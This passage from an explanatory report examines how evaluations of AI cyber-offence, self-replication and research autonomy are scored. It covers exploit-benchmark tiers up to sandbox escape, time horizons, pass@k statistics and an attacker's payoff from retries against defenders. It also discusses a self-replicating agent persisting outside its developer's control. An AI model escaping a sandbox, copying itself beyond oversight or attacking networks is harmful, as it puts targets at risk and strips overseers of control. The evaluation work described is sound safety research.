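If Lee and Brumley had counted only the last row, all eight publicly available models they tested would have tied at zero. The other rows show large differences between the models and where each one got stuck. Kimi K2.6 could trigger bugs but couldn't turn them into control over memory. Opus 4.7 could do that but never got out of the sandbox. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on more bugs than any other public model, but only GPT-5.5 got out of the sandbox, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the row.

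Partial credit makes Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 look much smaller. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that, on the public leaderboard, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 capabilities out of 16, less than twice GPT-5.5's average of 5.51. But Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 bugs, more than ten times as many as GPT-5.5, which did so on two.

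The difference is even starker for Kimi K3, a later Chinese model. In a joint test by the UK institute and its American counterpart, it scored 32% on ExploitBench but didn't achieve code execution, the last row of the table, on any of the 41 bugs (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A score of 32% is about five capabilities per bug, the number in the first two tiers. A model that triggered every bug in all the ways the test checks, and did nothing more, would score 31%. A model that wrote complete exploits for nine bugs and only reached the faulty code in the other 32 would get the same score, though it would be far more dangerous.

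The leading US models averaged 76.2% in the same test and achieved code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 bugs, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If each of those 20 counts as a full score, the models averaged between eight and nine of the 16 capabilities on the other 21 bugs. The three tiers up to control inside the sandbox contain nine capabilities, so a typical failed attempt probably stopped at the sandbox.

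Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in one of ten runs. A model that can't write a browser exploit can still take over a weakly defended network, because the two tasks require different skills.

### What a perfect score on ExploitBench shows

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI explains that the ExploitBench leaderboard score is the average share of capabilities an agent reaches across its runs. Generality Labs' *ExploitBench*, a version of the test for a common evaluation framework, gives 16 out of 16 to any run that achieves code execution, even if the run never demonstrated some of the lower capabilities. Other runs get one point per capability. Under either rule, a perfect score requires code execution on all 41 bugs.

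This is strong evidence that the model can turn a known V8 bug into a working exploit, but not that it can find such bugs, because the patch shows the agent where to look. Lee and Brumley also left out the work of turning an exploit into a usable weapon, such as hiding it from security software or making it work when the attacker doesn't know the target's exact version. Code execution in V8 gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab, and reaching the rest of the computer takes another exploit.

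The bugs are also public, so a model may have seen exploits for them in training. The ExploitBench grader makes it hard to get credit by copying one. It tests each exploit in three rounds, rearranges memory between them, and gives credit only if the exploit works in all three. In the original tests, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit for them. But a model could still remember the general technique that worked on a particular bug.

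OpenAI, which rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability, built a second test because of this concern. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes 20 high-severity V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on them, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

Memory is not the only possible reason for the drop from 100% to 39%, because the new test is also harder in other ways. It includes official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI notes that some of the bugs may not allow code execution, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. The drop for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 78.5% to 5.5%, is even harder to interpret. The new test measures how often a model achieves code execution, while the 78.5% almost certainly includes partial credit, so some of that drop comes from the scoring rule. The 300-turn limit also lowered the model's score, which rose to 11.5% with fewer limits.

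### Are milestones worth the trouble?

Milestones are most useful when no model can finish the task. Without them, DeepRed's results and the public models' results on ExploitBench would be almost all zeros. But milestones have several problems.

One limitation is that a list of milestones follows a particular route to the solution. Al-Kaswan and colleagues accept that a writeup may describe only one of several solutions, and suggest a separate list for each. They didn't see any agent take an alternative route in the runs they checked by hand. I expect that to change with stronger agents, and results from another suite support this.

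ExploitGym asks agents to capture a flag by exploiting one of 898 known bugs, and an AI judge decides whether the agent used the intended bug. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended bug. The older Opus 4.6 captured 36, 15 of them through the intended bug. So 31% of Mythos Preview's captures and 58% of Opus 4.6's did not use the intended bug. Milestones based on that bug would have given those runs little credit, even though they captured the flag.

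The simplest fix is to give full marks to any run that reaches the goal, even if it skipped steps. That doesn't help a run that fails on a route the designers didn't anticipate, so they also need to map more routes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* builds its scenarios around attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes an attacker could take and what each action requires. This takes a lot of design work, and an agent may still find a route that isn't in the tree.

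Milestones also tend to give credit for easy early work. In DeepRed, agents made most of their progress in the first 20 turns and then tended to get lost. In ExploitBench, two of the 16 capabilities only require reaching the faulty code, which the patch points to, so nearly every model starts with 12.5%. If we assume that Kimi K3 and the older GLM-5.2 always earned those two, removing them lowers Kimi K3's score from 32% to about 23% and GLM-5.2's from 24% to about 14%. Kimi K3's score is then about 1.7 times GLM-5.2's, up from 1.3 times.

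Evaluators could give harder milestones more weight, as Irregular's SOLVE+ formula would allow, but publishing the result for each tier is simpler and avoids arguments about the weights. They could also record milestones but count only complete solutions, as BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* does with 100 web challenges of four parts each. Claude Opus 5 leads with 22 challenges solved. Under this scoring, a model that proved three parts of every challenge would score zero despite completing 300 of the 400 parts.

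Partial credit can also depend on how often an agent submits its work. Lee and Brumley tested automatic reminders that told agents to submit what they had and to keep going if they stopped early. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13, but still didn't achieve code execution on any. Mythos Preview rose from 35 bugs to 37 on the same tier, while its complete exploits fell from 18 to 16. Changes of two bugs could be chance, but GPT-5.5's increase is large enough that evaluators should either use the same reminders for every model they compare or use no reminders at all.

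Judge error is the easiest of these problems to avoid if a program can check each milestone, but such checks take a lot of work to build. Lee and Brumley added about 1,000 lines of code to V8's test program, and another browser engine would need its own version. Their checks are also strict, so an exploit that works in two rounds out of three gets no credit. DeepRed's method works for any challenge with a good writeup, but people have to label a sample of runs first. They should also check whether the judge's mistakes tend to raise or lower scores before anyone relies on small differences between models.

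## How are evaluations of autonomy and AI research scored?

Some evaluators test the parts of a long task separately, as they do with capture-the-flag milestones. Others compare an agent's result on one task with human experts' results, or calculate a time horizon from its successes on many tasks of different lengths.

### Testing the parts of self-replication

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, has separate tests for self-replication skills such as passing identity checks and buying computing power. To copy itself, an AI system also has to move its files to a new computer and keep the copy running.

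It is hard to estimate a model's chance of replicating from its results on the separate parts. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs on each of five parts but never passes the sixth, an identity check. Its average success rate is 75%, but it will fail any sequence that includes the check. Multiplying the six rates gives zero, which could also be wrong, because the model might find a cloud provider that doesn't check identities.

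Separate tests also supply whatever the earlier parts should have produced, such as a working account with money in it. In a real attempt, the agent would have only what it had obtained itself, and the provider might close the account partway through.

Evaluators can report both partial progress and end-to-end success. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) does this for agents that try to reproduce published findings from the social and behavioural sciences. It has 39 tasks, each with a pass/fail outcome, and 3,128 checkpoints for partial credit, or about 80 per task.

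### Scoring research against human experts

METR's RE-Bench (2024) contains seven machine learning research tasks that human experts worked on for about eight hours each. Agents receive a continuous score, so a better solution scores higher than a mediocre one.

A continuous score needs a reference point, usually what a person achieves in a fixed time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) counted an RE-Bench run as a success if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 40% of runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11%. With about eight runs per task, the gap between the two Claude models is about four runs out of 56, and the pass/fail results don't show how close the failed runs came.

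Kwa and colleagues also tried keeping the continuous scores. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon from about one hour to nearly two, which they consider too high. An agent that scores 0.5 in every run never matches a human expert, but it has the same average as an agent that matches the expert in half its runs and scores zero in the rest.

RE-Bench's successors compare agents with people over a range of budgets. *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two regular contributors estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, which METR priced at roughly $2,500. METR then ran six agents from a record of 85.56 seconds and looked for each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which its improvement equalled what the same money would buy in human work.

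The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At $2,500 for each 1% improvement, a $3,000 horizon means cutting the training time by about 1.2%, or one second. Agents could beat people on a small budget but fell behind on a larger one, as they had on RE-Bench.

Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the best result will seem to improve even if none of the changes helps. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' contributions. Cyber ranges mostly avoid the problem of chance gains because a captured password either works or doesn't.

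METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's performance on a "Budget NanoGPT Speedrun". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed whether it trains models on NanoGPT. If a developer does, its model's score will overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar research problems.

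Continuous scores can also measure how much a model helps people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This gain is relative to Opus 4.6, and the gain over working without AI could be larger or smaller.

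### How different metrics read the same curves

Each of these comparisons takes one reading from a curve that plots score against money, tokens or time spent. A July 2026 METR note on capability metrics describes how to take such readings when evaluators have one curve for an agent and another for a human.

The invented example below shows the percentage by which two agents and a human expert speed up a program. Scores change linearly between the budgets shown.

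| Budget | Human | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $2,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| $4,000 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| $8,000 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

A is ahead at $500 and B is ahead at $8,000, so an evaluator who reports the score at a single budget can rank either first. Measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score has the same problem. A reaches 3% for $500, a third of what B needs, but never reaches 5%.

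B has the higher expenditure horizon. It falls behind the human above about $5,300, while A falls behind above $3,000. But A saves more money, because it does $3,000 worth of human work for $500, a saving of $2,500. B's largest saving is $2,000, when it does $4,000 worth of human work for half the price.

An evaluator could also give each agent the same budget and set the pass mark at 4%, the result the human achieved for $4,000. B would pass and A would fail. A continuous version of this test would value A's result at $3,000 of human work and B's at $5,000, showing that A came fairly close.

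A is the better choice for someone who wants cheap help with small improvements. B raises more concern about AI systems taking over research from people, because its results keep improving as the budget grows.

Some of these metrics stop working as agents improve. If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. Evaluators can still compare what the agent and the human each spend to reach a given score.

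### How METR calculates a time horizon

The time horizon combines pass/fail results from many tasks. The calculation has five steps.

1. METR takes the geometric mean of the times in which skilled people completed each task. (For two times, this is the square root of their product, so one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average.) Where it lacks a reliable time, it uses an estimate.
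2. An agent attempts every task several times.
3. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. If the task has a continuous score, METR first sets a pass mark that represents human performance.
4. METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. Each task in a family of *n* similar tasks has a weight of 1/√*n*, so nine variations on one puzzle count as much as three unrelated tasks.
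5. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The fit chooses *α*, which reflects the agent's overall ability, and *β*, the slope, which sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*.

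With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by *e*^(−0.6), or about 0.55. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have a 35% chance on a ten-hour task and a 23% chance on a 20-hour task.

These hours measure how long a task takes a person, and agents usually finish much faster. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore always succeed at some dangerous tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon.

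### How reliable does the agent have to be?

The horizon for any other success rate *q* follows from the same curve:

*h*(*q*) = *h*(50%) × 2^(−ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) / *β*)

For 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by a slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues, who found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. For an agent with a five-hour 50% horizon, the curve gives these results:

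| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25 hours |
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 95% | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 1.5 minutes |

The right row depends on the use. A company that wants an agent to run its payroll might need a 99% success rate, while 20% could be enough for an attacker who can tolerate several failures.

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

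Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the formula. METR (2026) points out that a two-parameter curve can't fit high and low success rates separately, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Suppose the agent above starts to solve a few very long tasks and does no worse on anything else. The new fit might have a 50% horizon of 5.5 hours and a flatter slope of 0.5, which would lower the 80% horizon from an hour to 48 minutes.

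The opposite happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, but its 50% horizon on the original suite was only 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

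### Published horizons and their error bars

The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
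| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The top of the interval is about three times the bottom for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than twelve times the bottom for Opus 4.6. The two Opus intervals overlap so much that the table can't show how far apart those two models are.

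The main reason is that too few tasks were hard enough for Opus 4.6 to fail. Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires plenty of results on both shorter and longer tasks. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a few extra successes on the longest ones could change the estimate by days. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

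Human times are least reliable for the tasks that matter most for strong models. METR measured times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. AI models failed it in all 30 runs, which is less surprising if it is counted as a 90-minute task than as a five-minute one.

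*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting how long a task takes people from how well models do on it, so that evaluators wouldn't need a new human study for every benchmark. But if two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for models, as Nguyen and Fithian report, evaluators can't tell from model results which of the two a person would finish sooner.

Another response is to limit how many tokens the agents can use. METR's note on metrics quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. The cap keeps models distinguishable, but the resulting horizons understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could get from the models.

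By June 2026, METR could no longer establish an upper limit on a model's abilities with the tasks it had, even when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). METR still considered Mythos 5 unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can grade is therefore weak evidence of how well models do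 research that depends on judgement.

### When is partial progress worth something?

Partial scores suit research in which each gain has value on its own. If an agent tries to make a training program 10% faster and manages 5%, the developer can keep the improvement and someone else can build on it. A pass mark of 10% would give the agent no credit for this work, even though a developer might have paid thousands of dollars for it.

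An intruder who completes half an attack may end up with nothing. The defenders may have noticed, changed the passwords and closed the way in, which would make the next attempt harder than the first. A partial intrusion is valuable mainly if the intruder can sell the stolen passwords or pass the access to someone who can finish the attack.

Some research projects resemble an intrusion in that they depend on one breakthrough and may produce no results until it arrives. METR warns that its spending curves work best where progress is fairly smooth. An agent can also make steady progress towards the wrong goal. METR saw Mythos 5 focus on poorly chosen measures of success during an open-ended research task.

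Self-replication has features of both. An agent that can do everything except earn money won't last long by itself, because it will stop running when it can't pay for its server. But if it has already moved its files to a computer outside the developer's control, someone else could restart it.

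## What does one success in several attempts show?

A completion rate describes a single attempt, but an attacker who can try again may need only one attempt to work. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance that *k* runs all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, 46% in 12 and 79% in 30. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists three attempts for Cybench, 12 for OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A task that an agent solves 5% of the time would probably count as unsolved in the Cybench results and as solved in Anthropic's.

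### Estimating pass@k from a set of runs

Evaluators don't know *p*. They only know that *c* of their *n* runs succeeded. The obvious approach is to put *c*/*n* into the formula above, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that the result is biased. They proposed the estimator that most evaluators now use:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

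Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* runs that contain no success.

Model B in the invented six-step example succeeded in three of ten runs. There are 120 ways to pick three of those ten runs, and 35 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. Using the 30% success rate in the simple formula gives about 0.66.

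A smaller example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50%, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and evaluators give it two runs. The simple formula gives 0% if both runs fail (a quarter of the time), 75% if one succeeds (half the time) and 100% if both succeed (a quarter of the time), so its average estimate is only 62.5%. The estimator from Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100% in the same cases, which averages to the correct 75%.

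A single estimate can still be far off, especially when *k* is close to *n*. Model B failed seven times, so any eight of its runs include a success, and the estimator gives a pass@8 of 100%. If the model's true success rate per attempt is 30%, the correct pass@8 is 94%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) therefore lists a large *n* relative to *k* as one of the estimator's two main assumptions. The other is that attempts are independent. Chen and colleagues took 200 samples per problem and estimated pass@k only up to *k* = 100.

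On a single task, pass@k adds no information to the success rate, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out. Evaluators who test a model on one cyber range can publish the number of successes and runs, and readers can calculate pass@k for any *k* from those.

### Succeeding every time

The opposite measure is the chance that all *k* runs succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it as pass^k ("pass hat k") and estimated it as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). Only one of the 120 possible sets of three runs from Model B contains three successes, so its pass^3 is below 1%, while its pass@3 is 71%.

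The gap is also large for current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 20 runs at each of 507 business tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Estimated chance that 20 runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |

Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20 of any model in the test, while Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth by average success rate but second by pass^20.

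Pass^k is the more relevant measure for a self-replicating system that must pay for its server every month, because one failure could end it.

### Averaging over several tasks

For a suite of tasks, evaluators calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Averaging the success rates first and then applying the pass@k formula gives a higher figure whenever some tasks are harder than others. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the correct version as 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*k*], where E is the average over tasks.

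In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks of similar length and never solved another third. If it solved the remaining tasks half the time, its average success rate was about 50%. The formula would turn that average into a pass@10 of 99.9%, but if the model really can't do a third of the tasks, its pass@10 can't be higher than about 67%.

On each task, the chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. The average over tasks can shrink much more slowly because of a few very hard tasks, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Suppose the success rates in a suite are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The average chance of failing all *k* attempts is then 1/(*k* + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If every task had a success rate of 50%, the chance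 would be 0.1% after ten attempts.

More generally, if the density of tasks with success rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero, the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts shrinks in proportion to *k*^(−*b*) once *k* is large. With a *b* of 0.3, ten times as many attempts would only halve that share.

After ten runs without a success, evaluators can't tell a task the agent solves once in 200 attempts from one it can never solve, so it is hard to predict what an attacker with a large budget could do. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the number of rarely solved tasks by fitting a curve to the distribution of success rates. On synthetic data, this predicted the effect of more attempts much more accurately than extending the pass@k curve directly. The prediction still depends on the shape of the fitted curve near a success rate of zero, where evaluators have the least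 data.

### What ten runs can show

An agent that fails all ten of its runs could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Evaluators would need 59 failures in a row to rule out rates above 5% with the same confidence, and 299 to rule out rates above 1%.

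The table gives two-sided 95% intervals for three results, calculated in three ways. (The upper limit for 0 of 10 is higher than 26% here because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

| Successes | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 2% to 58% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 30% to 90% |

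The normal approximation, the method in most introductory textbooks, gives a zero-width interval for 0 of 10, as if ten failures proved that success was impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested methods for calculating intervals on simulated results with known success rates. Even with 100 results per test, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian method because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for pass/fail results.

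Intervals this wide affect how people should read the UK AI Security Institute's results on The Last Ones, which the first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed in three of ten runs and the newer checkpoint in six of ten. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of results, gives a *p*-value of about 0.37, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 37% of the time.

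A *p*-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the versions are equally good, though. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the results give a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint is better at this range. But 20 runs are too few to tell whether its success rate doubled. Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 30% to 60%.

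Running the same tasks more often doesn't replace having more tasks. Five attempts at each of 70 capture-the-flag tasks produce 350 results, but an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so treating the results as 350 independent tests would make the error bars too narrow. To avoid this, *One Success Isn't Reliability* resamples whole tasks, each with all 20 of its runs, when it calculates error bars.

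Some evaluators require more than one success. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five runs solve it, to rule out lucky successes. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, it has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five runs and an 8% chance of solving it at least twice. Their rule is sensible for tracking progress between models, but a lucky success still gives an attacker access.

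A run of failures is also weak evidence if the test is bad at bringing out the ability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends measuring how often the test detects the ability in a model already known to have it (a positive control). If a capable model would succeed in 30% of runs, it would fail ten in a row only 3% of the time, so ten failures are good evidence that the tested model lacks the ability. If poor tools lowered the capable model's success rate to 5%, ten straight failures would happen 60% of the time and show very little. The paper finds that almost no evaluations report this detection rate.

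### Why identical runs end differently

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary when the same test is repeated. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two randomness settings on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

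An evaluator who ran the whole benchmark only once could get a higher or lower score by luck. The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words didn't help, because the hardware and software that run the model also introduce small differences.

In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs, the first 93 tokens were identical and the wording then differed slightly. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length, so small differences could grow over the rest of the run.

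Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes through the benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Scores on a single cyber range are much less certain because there are no other tasks to average over. If the true success rate at one range is 30%, the standard deviation of the score over ten runs is 14.5 points, compared with a typical 1.5 points for one pass through the benchmark in their study.

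Their results also show how much tasks differ in difficulty. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on average with one scaffold. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% every time. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so some problems were easy for the model and others were nearly impossible.

### The case for counting retries

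Wei and colleagues argue that attackers have good reasons to keep trying. They usually know whether an attack worked, because a successful one produces a flag, a password or access to an account. A break-in can also be worth far more than the failed attempts cost. A long cyber-range run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85. At that price, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time would cost an average of $1,700 per success.

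Repeated attempts help much more when success can be checked. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, that solved 37.7% of programming problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when a program tested them all, but only 44.5% when the researchers picked the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability. McFadyen and colleagues found something similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Letting models submit further answers raised their scores by 25 points if they learned whether each answer was right and by nine points if they didn't.

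To measure what a determined attacker could gain, Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, a suite based on a hacking competition for high school students. The agent attempted each task 12 times, with up to 20 rounds of commands per attempt. Its average success rate in a single attempt was 58%.

The researchers then tried five ways to improve on this:

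- running the agent again from the start
- allowing more rounds per run
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

The best method raised performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 81%, using at most eight hours on an H100 AI chip. The computing cost less than $36.

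Rewriting the instructions helped more than anything else, including repeating the run, so an ordinary pass@k score can understate what an attacker could achieve with several attempts. The standard estimator doesn't work when the instructions are rewritten, because each attempt depends on the failures before it. The researchers instead recorded, after each attempt, whether any had succeeded so far.

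The 40% gain is for several attempts relative to one, so part of it comes from the extra chances and would appear even if the agent hadn't improved. The tasks were also easy by current standards, and there were only 36 of them, so each is worth almost three percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that retrying on a small budget can matter, but the size of the effect may be very different on a hard cyber range.

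Changes that improve a model's success on a single attempt can even lower its success over many. When Wei and colleagues trained the model for longer on its 33 successful runs, it did better on its first attempt at the practice tasks but worse over many attempts, because its solutions became more alike. Chen and colleagues found that low randomness worked best for one attempt and high randomness for 100. Evaluators who tune an agent for its average success rate may therefore underestimate its pass@k.

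### When failure has a cost

An attacker can retry freely when working on a copy of the target, such as a program on their own computer. Wei and colleagues call such environments non-stateful, because each attempt can start from the same position. A live network is stateful, because an account may lock after several wrong passwords or a firewall may block the attacker's address. For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt and use pass@1.

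Real targets often lie somewhere between these cases. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens will eventually succeed with probability

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

| Success rate per attempt | *d* = 10% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 100% |
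|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 5% | 34% | 10% | 5% |

With no risk of detection, both attackers would eventually succeed. If half of all failures alert the defenders, retrying raises the weaker attacker's chance only from 5% to about 10%. This calculation assumes every attempt starts from nothing, although a real attacker might keep a stolen password from an earlier failed attempt.

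In the UK AI Security Institute's first ranges, failures had no such consequence. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests in which an AI defender could change the network during the attack. In one test, the defender used a 30-minute head start to search logs and block common ways of moving between machines.

On a simulated company network without a defender, the attacking agent failed to take full control in one session and succeeded in another after about four hours. It also succeeded in both sessions against a defender, in just under five hours and just over twelve. With so few sessions, the defender's effect on the chance of success is unclear, but these tests do show that an active defender doesn't always stop an attack.

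Detection also matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which company they hack. With a 5% success rate, a criminal who tried once at each of 100 companies would break into five on average, even if every failure led to a permanent block. For this attacker, the relevant *k* is the number of targets. A spy who needs one particular company's files has far fewer chances.

### Repeated runs share blind spots

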